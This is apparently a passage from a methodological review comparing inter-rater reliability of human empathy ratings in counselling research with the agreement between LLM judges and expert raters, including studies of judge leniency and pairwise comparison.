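Noble, Godfrey and colleagues (2018), in *Treatment fidelity in the Camden Weight Loss (CAMWEL) intervention*, found lower agreement. Two raters scored 22 recorded consultations in which a nurse, two osteopaths and two fitness trainers advised people who wanted to lose weight. For MITI empathy, the ICC for the two raters' average was 0.53, equivalent to 0.36 for one rater. The 95% confidence interval around the 0.53 ran from −0.14 to 0.80, so the result is compatible with anything from no agreement to excellent agreement.

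The same raters scored the same consultations on a seven-point empathy item from a therapeutic alliance scale, which measures the bond between helper and client. The averaged ICC was 0.79, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.91, which is equivalent to 0.65 for one rater.

That figure measures consistency, so it doesn't count the difference between the two raters' averages, 3.8 and 4.6, as error. Counting it would lower the single-rater figure to about 0.58.

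Agreement was also mixed in other MITI trials. In *Treatment Fidelity of a Nurse-Led Motivational Interviewing-Based Pre-Treatment in Pain Rehabilitation*, agreement between two raters ranged from poor to excellent across the codes. Even so, both raters' scores supported the main finding that nurses trained in motivational interviewing got higher overall ratings than the control group. Random errors partly cancel in a group average, so ratings too noisy to judge one nurse can still be good enough to compare two groups.

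Raters have less information when they see only a short segment. In *Empathy, Challenge, and Psychophysiological Activation in Therapist–Client Interaction*, Voutilainen, Henttonen and colleagues (2018) showed two untrained students 694 remarks by five Finnish psychodynamic therapists, with a little of the talk that preceded each remark. The students relied on first impressions to rate how empathic the therapist appeared, from 1 to 9. The ICC for the average of their ratings was 0.58, which implies about 0.41 for one student's ratings. Voutilainen and colleagues thought higher agreement might be hard to reach without more context, and noted that these therapists expressed emotion sparingly, so the students had to notice small differences.

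### Warmth and positive regard

Noble and colleagues' raters agreed about warmth at least as well as they agreed about empathy. On the alliance scale, the averaged ICC for warmth was 0.81, with an interval from 0.54 to 0.92, which implies a reliability of 0.68 for a single rater. But the ICC for supportive encouragement, a closely related item, was only 0.58, and its interval extended just below zero. A sample of 22 consultations is too small to support strong conclusions about differences between items.

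An older study of written replies found less agreement about positive regard than about empathy. Teta (1976), in *The Effect of the Counselor's Intolerance on the Expressed Level of Empathy*, asked 42 trainee counsellors to write responses to recorded client statements. Two judges read typed copies and rated each response from 1 to 7 for understanding, acceptance (the scale for unconditional positive regard) and genuineness. The scales were simplified versions of Charles Truax's. Teta chose judges without clinical training because earlier research suggested that clinicians tended to rate from their own clinical judgement instead of following the scale's definitions.

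The judges rated 672 responses to audiotaped statements and 1,680 responses to actors on video. Reliability for empathy was 0.77 on the audiotape set and 0.72 on the video set. For positive regard, it was 0.62 and 0.58. Teta describes the reliability formula both as the reliability of the judges' mean rating and as the average correlation between judges, which are different quantities. If the figures are for the mean, a single judge's reliability was about 0.56 to 0.63 for empathy and 0.41 to 0.45 for positive regard.

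These results were ordinary for the time. Teta took the minimum for the judges in training, 0.60, from a large study that Carl Rogers and colleagues published in 1967.

The judges may have agreed less about regard because the trainees' scores for it varied less than their scores for empathy, leaving smaller differences to detect. On totals that could run from 20 to 140, the standard deviation was about 6.7 for regard and 8.5 for empathy.

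The judges may also have had trouble telling regard from genuineness and empathy. They rated all three scales together, and the totals for regard correlated 0.85 with those for genuineness and 0.63 with those for empathy. A single factor accounted for 80% of the variance. If both judges gave higher scores to replies they liked, and they liked the same ones, they would appear to agree about regard.

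The table below lists reported reliability figures for empathy and for warmth or regard. The last column uses the Spearman-Brown formula to convert figures for averaged ratings to the reliability of one rater.

| Study | Scale and material | Reported reliability | One rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decker and colleagues | Therapist Empathy Scale, 315 sessions | 0.87 to 0.91 | Not specified in the abstract |
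| Lee and colleagues | Therapist Empathy Scale, 61 videos | 0.90, mean of two | 0.82 |
| Noble and colleagues | Alliance scale, empathy, 22 recordings | 0.79, mean of two | 0.65 |
| Noble and colleagues | Alliance scale, warmth, 22 recordings | 0.81, mean of two | 0.68 |
| Noble and colleagues | MITI empathy, 22 recordings | 0.53, mean of two | 0.36 |
| Voutilainen and colleagues | Empathy from 1 to 9, 694 segments | 0.58, mean of two | 0.41 |
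| Teta | Empathy from 1 to 7, written replies | 0.72 and 0.77, type unclear | 0.56 to 0.77 |
| Teta | Positive regard from 1 to 7, written replies | 0.58 and 0.62, type unclear | 0.41 to 0.62 |

### Why the range is so wide

Averaging scores across raters raises the reported figures, but it doesn't explain their range. The clearly labelled results for empathy run from 0.53 to 0.90. Converted to single-rater figures, they run from 0.36 to 0.82, a slightly wider range. Averaging mainly causes confusion when a reader compares a figure for one rater with a figure for several.

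A better explanation is that therapists differ more in some samples and on some scales. Noble and colleagues' two empathy ratings are a good test because the same raters made both from the same recordings. The published ICCs and standard deviations are enough to calculate how much of the variation was random error and how much reflected differences between consultations.

| Empathy rating | Random error of one rater | Differences between consultations |
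|---|---|---|
| MITI, 1 to 5 | 0.52 points (13% of the range) | 0.39 points (10%) |
| Alliance scale, 1 to 7 | 0.86 points (14% of the range) | 1.18 points (20%) |

These are standard deviations, and the percentages give each as a share of the scale's full length. The raters were about equally precise on both scales. Reliability was higher on the alliance scale because the consultations were twice as spread out on it.

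The gap between the two ICCs has several possible explanations. Many of these advisors may have fitted the MITI's description of a middle score, an active attempt with modest success. Warmth, which the MITI excludes, may also have influenced the alliance item, and would have spread its scores out if the advisors differed more in warmth than in understanding. The gap could also be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap a good deal.

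Rating looks easy when the material covers the whole scale. Teta describes experiments by the psychologist David Shapiro in which untrained people ranked published examples that Truax and Robert Carkhuff had chosen to illustrate different levels of empathy. The participants' average ranking correlated 0.90 with the official order in one experiment, and 0.86, 0.90 and 0.70 in three later ones. Real sessions tend to vary less than these examples, and so do replies from current chatbots.

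The high ICC from Hong Kong seems to reflect the raters' precision instead. The random error in one rater's total was about 3.4 points on a scale with a 54-point range, or 6%, less than half the proportion in the weight-loss study. Lee and colleagues remark that their sample contained no very unempathic therapists, so extreme cases did not inflate the ICC.

That is partly because a total over nine items averages out some of the error in each item. But nine items from one rater don't help as much as nine raters would. The items had an internal consistency of 0.96, so a rater who formed too favourable an impression of a therapist would probably have scored most items too high. The observers also watched the whole session on video, whereas Noble and colleagues' raters had recordings from ordinary clinics, some of them audio only.

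The number of therapists also matters. Voutilainen and colleagues' 694 remarks came from five therapists, about 140 each. After seeing the same therapist dozens of times, a rater may start giving that person a habitual score. If two raters form the same impression of the five therapists, they will agree across hundreds of remarks without judging each one afresh, and we will learn little from their ICC about how they would rate a sixth. In Decker and colleagues' study, by contrast, each therapist contributed three or four sessions on average.

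Teta made this kind of recognition harder by having the judges read typed replies in random order. The judges couldn't recognise a voice, but they might still have noticed a favourite phrase. Someone comparing five chatbots would face the same problem, since chatbots also have recognisable habits of wording.

Published figures probably overstate how well raters agree, because researchers tend to remove unreliable ratings. Teta trained three judges and dropped one whose ratings correlated poorly with the other two judges' and were inconsistent when the same material was rated again. *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings*, a trial that used the MITI to assess group sessions, left all five overall ratings out of its analyses because their reliability was low. Dropping bad measurements is good practice, but a new team should expect lower agreement at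 its first attempt than a figure based only on the remaining raters and items.

### Overall impressions and counts of behaviour

The MITI rates the same conversation in two ways, which can then be compared. In the manual for version 4.2, from CASAA, an addiction research centre at the University of New Mexico, a global score is one number from 1 to 5 meant to capture the coder's overall judgement of the entire interaction. A behaviour count is a running tally of specific things the interviewer does, such as asking questions or offering reflections, which are statements that give back what the client has said.

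Counts were the more reliable of the two in the weight-loss consultations, but with many exceptions. The averaged ICCs were:

| What the raters scored | ICC, mean of two |
|---|---|
| Count: giving information | 0.86 |
| Count: simple reflections | 0.83 |
| Count: MI-adherent statements | 0.81 |
| Count: closed questions | 0.65 |
| Count: complex reflections | 0.63 |
| Count: open questions | 0.53 |
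| Count: MI-non-adherent statements | 0.37 |
| Global: keeping to the topic (direction) | 0.83 |
| Global: empathy | 0.53 |
| Global: collaboration | 0.37 |
| Global: drawing out the client's own reasons (evocation) | 0.34 |
| Global: supporting the client's autonomy | Scale not reliable |

Median agreement is 0.65 for the behaviour counts and 0.37 for the global ratings. The community trial is consistent with this, since its researchers dropped the global scores but kept the behaviour counts.

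Counting is easiest when the form of the words determines the category. Any coder should be able to tell that "Had you ever refused her before?" is a closed question. The sentence before it, in the probing reply to the woman whose sister had stopped speaking to her, is harder to classify: "You said no, and her silence feels like proof that you're bad." A simple reflection restates what the person said and a complex one adds meaning, so the coder has to decide how much of the sentence's meaning was already in the user's message. A rater using Carkhuff's scale makes almost the same decision when choosing between levels 3 and 4.

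Identifying MI-non-adherent statements, which are remarks that go against the method, also takes judgement. The community trial's example is "You need to stop using drugs", but many are less blunt. In the weight-loss study, one rater found an average of 8.2 per consultation and the other 4.8. Complex reflections had the further problem of being rare, with averages of 0.9 and 0.4. Noble and colleagues point out that raters can code a behaviour more reliably when it occurs, because they can examine it and discuss their disagreements.

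Raters can also rank sessions similarly but record quite different counts. Giving information had the highest ICC of any behavior counted, at 0.86, but one rater recorded an average of 12.3 instances per consultation and the other 9.1.

Even experienced analysts can disagree about what a therapist is doing. Voutilainen and colleagues had two conversation analysts, each with five to ten years' experience, decide whether therapists' remarks challenged what the client had just said. A remark counted as challenging if it made an emotion more intense, moved attention from outside events to the client's inner experience, or changed the content of what the client had described. After discussing their disagreements on practice sessions, the analysts agreed on 75% of the remarks, with an average kappa of 0.47 and a range from 0.23 to 0.84. Voutilainen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement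 to borderline cases, in which a therapist rephrases the client's words but changes them slightly.

Even when counts are reliable, they measure something narrower than empathy. A counsellor could offer ten reflections that all miss the point. Decker and colleagues found that scores on the Therapist Empathy Scale correlated 0.50 to 0.67 with ratings of how much therapists used the basic techniques of motivational interviewing. Even at 0.67, the two ratings share only 45% of their variance. Behaviour counts are therefore useful for describing what a therapist or chatbot does, but they can't replace a judgement of how well either understands the person.

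### What raters lose in a transcript

A therapist's voice can change the meaning of a sentence. Cantonese shows this unusually clearly because speakers add short particles to the ends of sentences to convey attitudes that English speakers often express through intonation. Lee and colleagues give the example of a sentence meaning "they read books". Adding *me* turns it into a sceptical question, *gwaa* makes it a guess, and *lo* conveys that it is obvious.

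In one session, a client said his family had given him no money apart from a few New Year gifts, and the therapist answered "Yes *lo*." Lee and colleagues interpret this as closer to "needless to say, just as I predicted", with a hint of looking down on the situation. Without the particle *lo*, the answer would be sincere agreement. The observers gave the session 23 on a scale from 9 to 63, well below the average of 38.8. They had many other reasons for that score, but a rater who read only "Yes" in an English translation would miss this one.

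An English transcript could lose even more than a Cantonese one. Lee and colleagues cite research suggesting that languages which rely more on intonation tend to have fewer particles, so a transcript records less of the speaker's attitude. They also describe a study by Elina Weiste and Anssi Peräkylä, in which therapists validating a client's view tended to continue the client's intonation in a lower, softer voice, while those challenging it raised their pitch and volume. A transcript of "So you felt he let you down" wouldn't show which the therapist was doing.

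Transcripts also lose timing. Transcribers often remove words such as "um" and "you know", which help signal that a speaker is slowing down, changing topic or ready to let the other person talk. Unless someone marks the pauses, a reader can't tell whether a therapist waited before responding or cut the client off.

Acceptance seems particularly hard to judge from limited material. Noble and colleagues removed a checklist item on whether the advisor "shows acceptance of the participant" because raters couldn't score it reliably from sound alone. An advisor might have shown acceptance with a nod or a look. They also dropped an item on using analogies that were meaningful to the participant, because only the participant could say which ones were.

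This might help explain why agreement on warmth matched agreement on empathy in the recordings, while agreement on regard was lower in Teta's written replies. The comparison is weak because the studies also used different scales and raters and were four decades apart. None of these studies had raters score the same sessions from both a recording and a transcript, so they can't show how much reliability falls when the voice is missing.

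The trainees' replies are the closest match to chatbot output because they were written from the start, so nothing was lost in transcription and the judges saw everything a client would have seen. A recording of therapy gives raters more evidence than a chatbot's text does, so a reliability of 0.82 from video is a poor guide to how reliably they can rate that text.

### A realistic figure for one observer

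The reliability of one trained observer's rating of a therapist's empathy from a recording can reasonably be put at about 0.4 to 0.8. It is mostly between 0.4 and 0.65 for single overall scores and near 0.8 for nine-item totals from video. An evaluator who needs one planning figure for a single overall score could reasonably use 0.6.

A reliability coefficient *r* becomes easier to picture when two observers each say which of two randomly chosen sessions was more empathic. If their scores follow a normal distribution, the probability that they choose the same session is:

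P = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

Two observers whose ratings correlate at *r* = 0.4 agree on which of two therapists rates higher 63% of the time. Agreement rises to 70% at 0.6 and 80% at 0.8, compared with 50% for guessing. Two competent observers could therefore disagree about nearly one pair of therapists in three, even with ratings of ordinary reliability.

The range is only moderately certain because it comes from a handful of studies, some of which don't make clear whether their figures are for one rater or several. Its low end depends heavily on 22 weight-loss consultations. The high end is better supported, since two teams found high reliability with the Therapist Empathy Scale, but both rated therapists in training, and their results don't show how the scale would perform on text. The estimate of 0.68 for warmth comes from the same 22 consultations. The only figures for positive regard in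 writing come from Teta's two judges, and they put one judge's reliability between 0.41 and 0.62.

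## How well automated judges agree with human experts

Automated scoring of empathy is older than LLM judges. The 2015 study Rate My Therapist used speech recognition to transcribe 200 counselling sessions and a statistical model to predict observers' empathy ratings from the transcripts. The predictions correlated 0.65 with the ratings, which is respectable given that the observers' ICC was 0.60. That model needed training on sessions that people had already rated, whereas an LLM judge needs only a rubric and perhaps a few scored examples, so developers can use one with almost any scale.

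Results for LLM judges seem to conflict, in large part because the researchers measured different things. In one study, a judge agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. In another, judges ranked chatbots much as experts did but gave them far higher scores. In a third, two judges often disagreed about which replies were the most empathic.

### Three experts, three judges and a crowd

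Kumar and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 after a 2025 preprint. They used 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four datasets, in which one person describes a problem and another tries to help. Each dataset had its own framework of questions, with 21 questions across the four.

One framework was EPITOME, which has three components. Empathetic Dialogues covers empathy, relevance and fluency. Perceived Empathy covers, among other things, how much a response would make the person feel understood, validated, accepted or cared for. Lend an Ear, which the researchers designed themselves, covers behaviours such as encouraging the person to elaborate, giving unsolicited advice and dismissing emotions.

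Three of the co-authors served as the experts. Two were senior communications professors, and the third was a junior researcher who had trained with one of them. The judges were GPT-4o (August 2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025). The main results come from the Gemini model.

The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between Gemini and the experts' median rating. For crowdworkers, Kumar and colleagues report a median of 0.33 in their results but 0.20 in their discussion. The 21 values in their main table have a median of 0.33, so 0.20 is probably an error.

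Gemini came close to expert level as a judge but didn't quite reach it. Its median agreement with the experts (0.60) was slightly higher than their median agreement with each other (0.58), but this comparison favours Gemini because it was measured against the median of three experts, which is a steadier target than a single expert. By the same reasoning as the Spearman-Brown formula, a fourth expert as good as the other three would agree with their average at about 0.67.

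A supplementary table gives lower medians for the same style of prompt: 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude and 0.40 for GPT-4o. Gemini's median is about what one would expect if the table compares the judge with one expert at a time. GPT-4o's is low enough to show that the choice of judge affects agreement with experts.

### Visible behaviour and inferred understanding

Agreement varies widely between questions, which the medians don't show. The table shows ten of the 21 questions. The judge's figures are for Gemini, and both the judge and the crowd are compared with the experts' median rating.

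| Question | Between experts | Judge and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Validated (Perceived Empathy) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Understood (Perceived Empathy) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Accepted (Perceived Empathy) | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
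| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Validating emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Experts agreed most about behaviour that is visible in a transcript, such as asking a question or giving advice. They agreed less about whether a reply communicated understanding. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to their having to guess at intentions and feelings that the transcript doesn't show.

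Much of the disagreement on Interpretations came from one expert. The other two agreed with each other at 0.62 but with the third at only 0.26 and 0.29, apparently because the third had a different standard for what counts as an interpretation. The median of the three ratings mostly follows the two who agree, which helps explain how the judge could reach 0.59 agreement with the median when the typical pair of experts reached only 0.29. Validating emotions shows a similar pattern, with pairs at 0.25, 0.39 and 0.58.

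The judge tended to agree more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed more with each other. Across the 21 questions, the correlation between these two levels of agreement was 0.67, compared with 0.17 when the crowd took the judge's place. A developer who finds that experts disagree about a rubric should therefore expect the judge to be less reliable on it too.

Dismissing emotions is the main exception. The experts agreed moderately with one another about it, but the judge's kappa was only 0.17, and in the supplementary table all three judges scored between 0.11 and 0.14. Dismissive replies may have been rare, which would lower kappa. Even so, these scores are weak evidence that a judge can catch the replies a developer would most want to catch.

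Crowdworkers had trouble recognizing dismissiveness as well. In one of the Lend an Ear conversations, a helper wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everybody has. One of four crowdworkers agreed, and the others called it validating, encouraging or understanding.

The question about feeling accepted comes closest to positive regard. On that question, the judge's 0.45 was well below the experts' 0.57 but much better than the crowd's 0.18. None of the 21 questions covers whether the acceptance depends on what the person has said or done, so the study provides no evidence about unconditional regard.

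### Overlapping questions and misleading accuracy scores

Several of these questions may measure nearly the same thing. Kumar and colleagues checked this with the variance inflation factor, which shows how well the other questions in a framework predict the answer to one of them:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

A variance inflation factor (VIF) of 10 means that ratings on the other questions predict 90% of the variance in one question's ratings. The VIFs for the experts' ratings exceeded 10 on all three Empathetic Dialogues questions and on eight of the nine in Perceived Empathy. Good agreement on "validated", "accepted" and "cared for" is therefore largely one result counted several times. Researchers had found the same overlap on scales for therapists.

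The study also shows why a judge's accuracy can be hard to interpret. Researchers often treat the experts' rating as the right answer and report an F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. F1 gives no credit for a near miss, so if the experts' rating is 7, a judge that answers 6 scores no better than one that answers 1. F1 also tends to fall as the number of options rises. The experts' average F1 was 63.9 on EPITOME's three-point scale but 32.0 on Perceived Empathy's seven-point scale, even though their average kappa was higher on the seven-point scale (0.60 against 0.46).

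Some researchers split the scale into high and low, but then the result depends on where they split it. When Kumar and colleagues compared one expert with the crowd on the question about acceptance, F1 was 16.4 on the full scale. With a two-way split, it ranged from 45 to 94.7, depending on the threshold. At some thresholds, every question in Perceived Empathy had a perfect F1.

### What the judge knew and the raters didn't

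The experts received only a brief overview of each framework and the questions the crowdworkers answered. Kumar and colleagues therefore regard 0.58 as a lower bound on what experts could achieve. They cite an alpha of 0.73 that trained coders reached on a different scale for supportive messages.

The judge had additional help from its prompt, which included several pages of guidance with worked examples, such as validating feelings before solving problems and asking permission before giving advice, followed by three conversations that the experts had scored. The experts already held similar views about good support, so part of the judge's agreement with them may reflect a shared school of thought. Experts who considered timely advice empathic might have agreed with the judge less.

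The sample also made high agreement easier to reach. For the three published datasets, the researchers deliberately included conversations from the top and bottom quarters of the earlier crowd ratings. They also removed replies written by AI, so every helper in the study was human. Human strangers can be curt, self-absorbed or clumsy in ways that current chatbots seldom are, so the result may not carry over to polished chatbot replies.

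### Good rankings and inflated scores

In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) tested judges mainly on replies from models. Their dataset, MentalAlign-70k, has 1,000 messages about mental health, each with one reply from an existing counselling dataset and one from each of nine LLMs. Three people with psychiatric training rated the replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, without knowing their sources. Four judges did the same: GPT-4o (2024), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash (all 2025).

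Badawi and colleagues use "empathy" to mean the warmth, validation and concern in a reply, which is closer to positive regard. They use "understanding" to mean how accurately the reply reflects the user's experience, which is closer to expressed empathy.

| Attribute | Judge | Consistency ICC (95% interval) | Absolute-agreement ICC | Points above experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.91 (0.43 to 0.96) | 0.47 | 0.64 |
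| Empathy | o4-mini | 0.88 (0.48 to 0.95) | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Empathy | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.84 (0.40 to 0.92) | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Empathy | GPT-4o | 0.84 (0.33 to 0.89) | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Understanding | o4-mini | 0.87 (0.64 to 0.94) | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Understanding | GPT-4o | 0.82 (0.55 to 0.88) | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Understanding | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.79 (0.56 to 0.96) | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Understanding | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 (0.14 to 0.78) | 0.18 | 0.40 |

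For empathy, all four judges ranked the models much as the experts did but scored them more than half a point higher. The experts' average was close to 4, so the judges' scores were near the top of the scale. If a developer required a model's replies to average 4.5 for empathy, the experts would pass one of the nine models, while GPT-4o's scores averaged 4.78 across the models it judged.

Badawi and colleagues calculated these ICCs from each model's average scores over the 1,000 conversations, not from scores for single replies, and averaging cancels much of the error in individual scores. They also left out each judge's scores for its own replies. With only nine averages to compare, the intervals are very wide. Claude's ICC of 0.91 for empathy is compatible with a true value as low as 0.43.

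Agreement between human and automated ratings can look different for single replies, as the ratings that Badawi and colleagues print for one conversation show. A user describes constant worries and says they feel self-conscious and think they are fat. The human rater gave seven of the ten replies a 3 for empathy, two a 4 and one a 5. GPT-4o gave nine of them a 5 and the other a 4. The reply that the human preferred was among those nine, so GPT-4o's empathy scores did not distinguish it from the other eight.

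Across all the replies, the published errors and standard deviations imply that the judges' scores correlated at about 0.5 with the human ratings for empathy, and at between 0.33 and 0.47 for understanding. These correlations are far below those for whole models, but disagreement among the three experts could explain some of the gap. Badawi and colleagues don't report how well the experts agreed.

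One suggested correction for a lenient judge is to subtract the average amount by which its scores exceed the experts'. This works reasonably well for model averages if the excess is about the same for every model, but it can't separate replies that all received a 5. GPT-4o's empathy scores were closer together than the experts', with a standard deviation of 0.60 against 0.98.

### Leniency in newer judges

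The problem persists with newer models. The August 2026 version of *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* compares four judges released in 2026 (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5) with 15 counselling experts. The judges and experts scored 18 complete sessions in Japanese, in which one LLM played the counsellor and another the client. Each session received eight to ten expert ratings, and each judge scored it three times.

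All four judges scored overall quality more than a point too high on the five-point scale:

| Judge | Overall quality, points above experts | Average distance from experts, five scales |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.17 | 0.60 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.37 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.53 | 1.04 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.93 | 1.21 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the sessions a nearly perfect average of 4.88 for overall quality, while the experts' average works out to a mediocre 2.95 or so.

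Leniency was less uniform for empathy. GPT-5.5 scored it significantly higher than the experts did for all three counsellor setups, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Fable 5 each did so for one. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant difference for any setup, though with six sessions per setup the study could have missed a modest difference. Opus 4.8 was also within a tenth of a point of the experts on partnership (working with the client as an equal). Applying a single leniency correction to every scale would therefore have moved some of its scores further from the experts' scores.

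The researchers compared each judge's three runs to measure repeatability separately from accuracy. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single run ranged from 0.33 to 0.96 across judges and scales, and the more repeatable scores were not necessarily closer to the experts'.

The sessions dated from April 2024 and came from GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus. These models were much older than the judges, yet the judges found few faults in the sessions.

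Researchers haven't settled why automated judges are lenient, but the wording of rubrics probably contributes. In MentalAlign-70k, a 5 for empathy means "Deeply empathic, fully acknowledges and validates", and a 3 means the reply shows some signs of emotional understanding. Many chatbot replies open by acknowledging and validating the user's feelings, so a judge that applies the wording literally can easily justify a 5. An expert who has read hundreds of such openings may want something more specific, which the rubric doesn't require.

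The same automated judge could seem too generous to a psychologist but slightly harsh to a member of the public. Kumar and colleagues found that crowdworkers rated helpers more generously than experts did on 18 of the 21 questions, and that the judge's scores usually fell between the two.

### Choosing between two replies

A developer can avoid the effects of a judge's leniency by asking it which of two replies is better. A judge that would give both replies a 5 still has to choose one, so its tendency to score high doesn't affect the result.

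*HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support, took 300 unfinished conversations between a person in distress and a supporter, and collected possible next messages from both people and models. Human raters and LLM judges from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families compared the messages in pairs. Across 1,125 comparisons, the judges agreed with the humans 78.7% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 79.5% of the time. Among the judges, o3 (April 2025) agreed with the humans most often and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) least often.

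If the two messages are equally likely to win, chance agreement is 50%, and these percentages correspond to kappas of about 0.57 and 0.59. Kumar and colleagues got almost the same result from scores.

The human raters in *HEART* were recruits who had passed quality checks, not clinicians, so the study shows agreement with careful lay readers. The paper is inconsistent about how many raters there were (15 or eight) and about whether they saw the rubric. Its methods section defines agreement as a match between the majority of judges and the majority of humans. Majority votes vary less than individual ratings, so a single judge and a single person would probably agree less often.

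Agreement fell to 61.3%, a kappa of about 0.23 for a two-way choice, on ambiguous pairs, where the humans had no clear consensus and the judges' scores were mixed. When the judges disagreed with the humans, they tended to favour warm replies that could have suited almost any conversation. Experiments on style and length can test this weakness directly. The judges also agreed with each other more often (85.9%) than with the humans, so when a developer's three judges agree, their agreement may reflect a shared preference that people don't have.

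Pairwise results have to be converted into ratings before anyone can rank many systems. *HEART* uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength θ:

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

The researchers rescaled the strengths to look like chess ratings. On that scale, a system with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. The ratings are relative, so a system can rank first even if an expert would find all of its replies inadequate. Pairwise comparison helps a developer choose between two versions of a model, but it can't show whether either is good enough to release.

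Raw agreement on pairwise comparisons can also be almost meaningless. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give better therapeutic replies and had clinicians compare its replies with those of the same model before this training. Excluding ties, their LLM judge matched the clinicians' majority on overall preference 70.3% of the time, while a single clinician matched the majority of the others 65.5% of the time.

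Beikzadeh and colleagues report that the automated judge, which seems to outperform the clinicians, picked the trained model every time. Its agreement with the clinicians was therefore the share of cases in which they preferred that model, and its kappa was zero. They note that Gwet's AC1 stayed high, but a high AC1 isn't evidence of judgement when the answer never changes. The clinicians were also a poor standard, since their own chance-corrected agreement on overall preference was only 0.048, counting ties.

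On safety, where the judge did vary its answers, it matched the majority in 71.6% of cases, against 80.0% for a single clinician.

### Two judges, two conclusions

The least encouraging result comes from *The Biased Oracle*, in which Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 to write what a doctor might say when telling a patient about a diagnosis such as obesity or pancreatic cancer. They varied the patient's age, sex, education and region of origin to produce 156 prompts. Both models then rated all the speeches, including their own, from 1 to 3 for cognitive empathy (understanding the patient's perspective) and affective empathy (sharing the patient's feelings).

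GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings correlated below 0.5, and GPT-4o's scores for affective empathy were about 0.3 points higher, a large gap on a scale with a range of only two points. The two judges also agreed little about which situations drew the most empathic speeches. The findings about age depended on which judge was used. Children and older patients appeared to receive more affective empathy than the middle-aged in GPT-4o's ratings, but Claude's ratings showed no significant difference between age groups.

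The rubric for affective empathy may explain some of the disagreement between judges. Its top score is defined as "Genuinely shares in and validates the speaker's emotional state", but no judge can tell from a text whether a language model genuinely shares an emotion. One judge might credit a sentence such as "I feel sad for you" and another might not. Cognitive empathy was easier to judge from the text, but nearly every group of speeches averaged between 2.8 and 3.0, so there were few differences for judges to agree on.

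Four members of the research team also rated some of GPT-4o's speeches. GPT-4o scored its own speeches significantly higher than they did on both scales, while Claude's scores did not differ significantly from theirs. Self-preference explains only part of this gap, because GPT-4o also scored Claude's speeches higher for affective empathy than Claude did. Both models' scores were further from the human average on speeches that the human raters disagreed about. *HEART* reports a similar pattern for its judges on ambiguous pairs. The human ratings are useful as a check on the judges, but they are a weak expert standard because there were only four raters, all from the research team.

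### Why the headline figures differ

Much of the conflict disappears when the results are put on the same statistic. Quadratically weighted kappa, which Kumar and colleagues used, can be calculated from the average squared error that Badawi and colleagues report for single replies:

κ_w = 1 − (mean squared error) / (V(judge) + V(expert) + bias²)

Here V is the variance of each one's scores, and bias is the average amount by which the judge scores too high.

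| Study | Headline figure | Approximate kappa for single items |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Median kappa 0.60 | 0.60 |
| *HEART* | 78.7% agreement | 0.57 |
| Badawi and colleagues, empathy | Consistency ICC 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.30 to 0.39 |
| Beikzadeh and colleagues, overall preference | 70.3% agreement | 0 |

So the study with the highest headline figure has one of the lowest kappas, partly because its judges are lenient. If the judges in MentalAlign-70k gave the right average score but otherwise made the same errors, their kappas for empathy would rise to between 0.44 and 0.48.

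The reference standard explains some of the remaining difference between the two studies. MentalAlign-70k seems to have used one expert's score for each reply, since the printed ratings are whole numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.60 would fall to about 0.52 if it were measured against one expert instead of the median of three. The gap between the studies then shrinks from more than 0.2 to less than 0.1, which differences in rubric, judge and sample could explain.

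A fair estimate of agreement between a good automated judge and one expert scoring the same reply or short conversation is therefore a kappa of about 0.45 to 0.55, after correcting for the judge's leniency. This is within the range of 0.4 to 0.65 for one trained observer's overall rating of a therapist. The estimate assumes a clear rubric and a judge from 2024 or 2025. The newer judges in the Japanese study were at least as lenient on overall quality, but the study's published differences in score level don't show how well those judges would rank individual replies.

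When the rated models differ little, agreement coefficients can be low even if the judges track the experts' averages closely. Badawi and colleagues found that the judges were unreliable on safety, with consistency ICCs from 0.26 to 0.69, and suggested that LLMs may lack the necessary expertise. But these ICCs were low because the models hardly differed on safety. The experts scored all nine between 4.46 and 4.96, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance, where the ICCs were 0.85 or higher. The judges tracked the experts' averages more closely on safety, with a residual variance of 0.012 to 0.018, compared with 0.024 to 0.064 for guidance.

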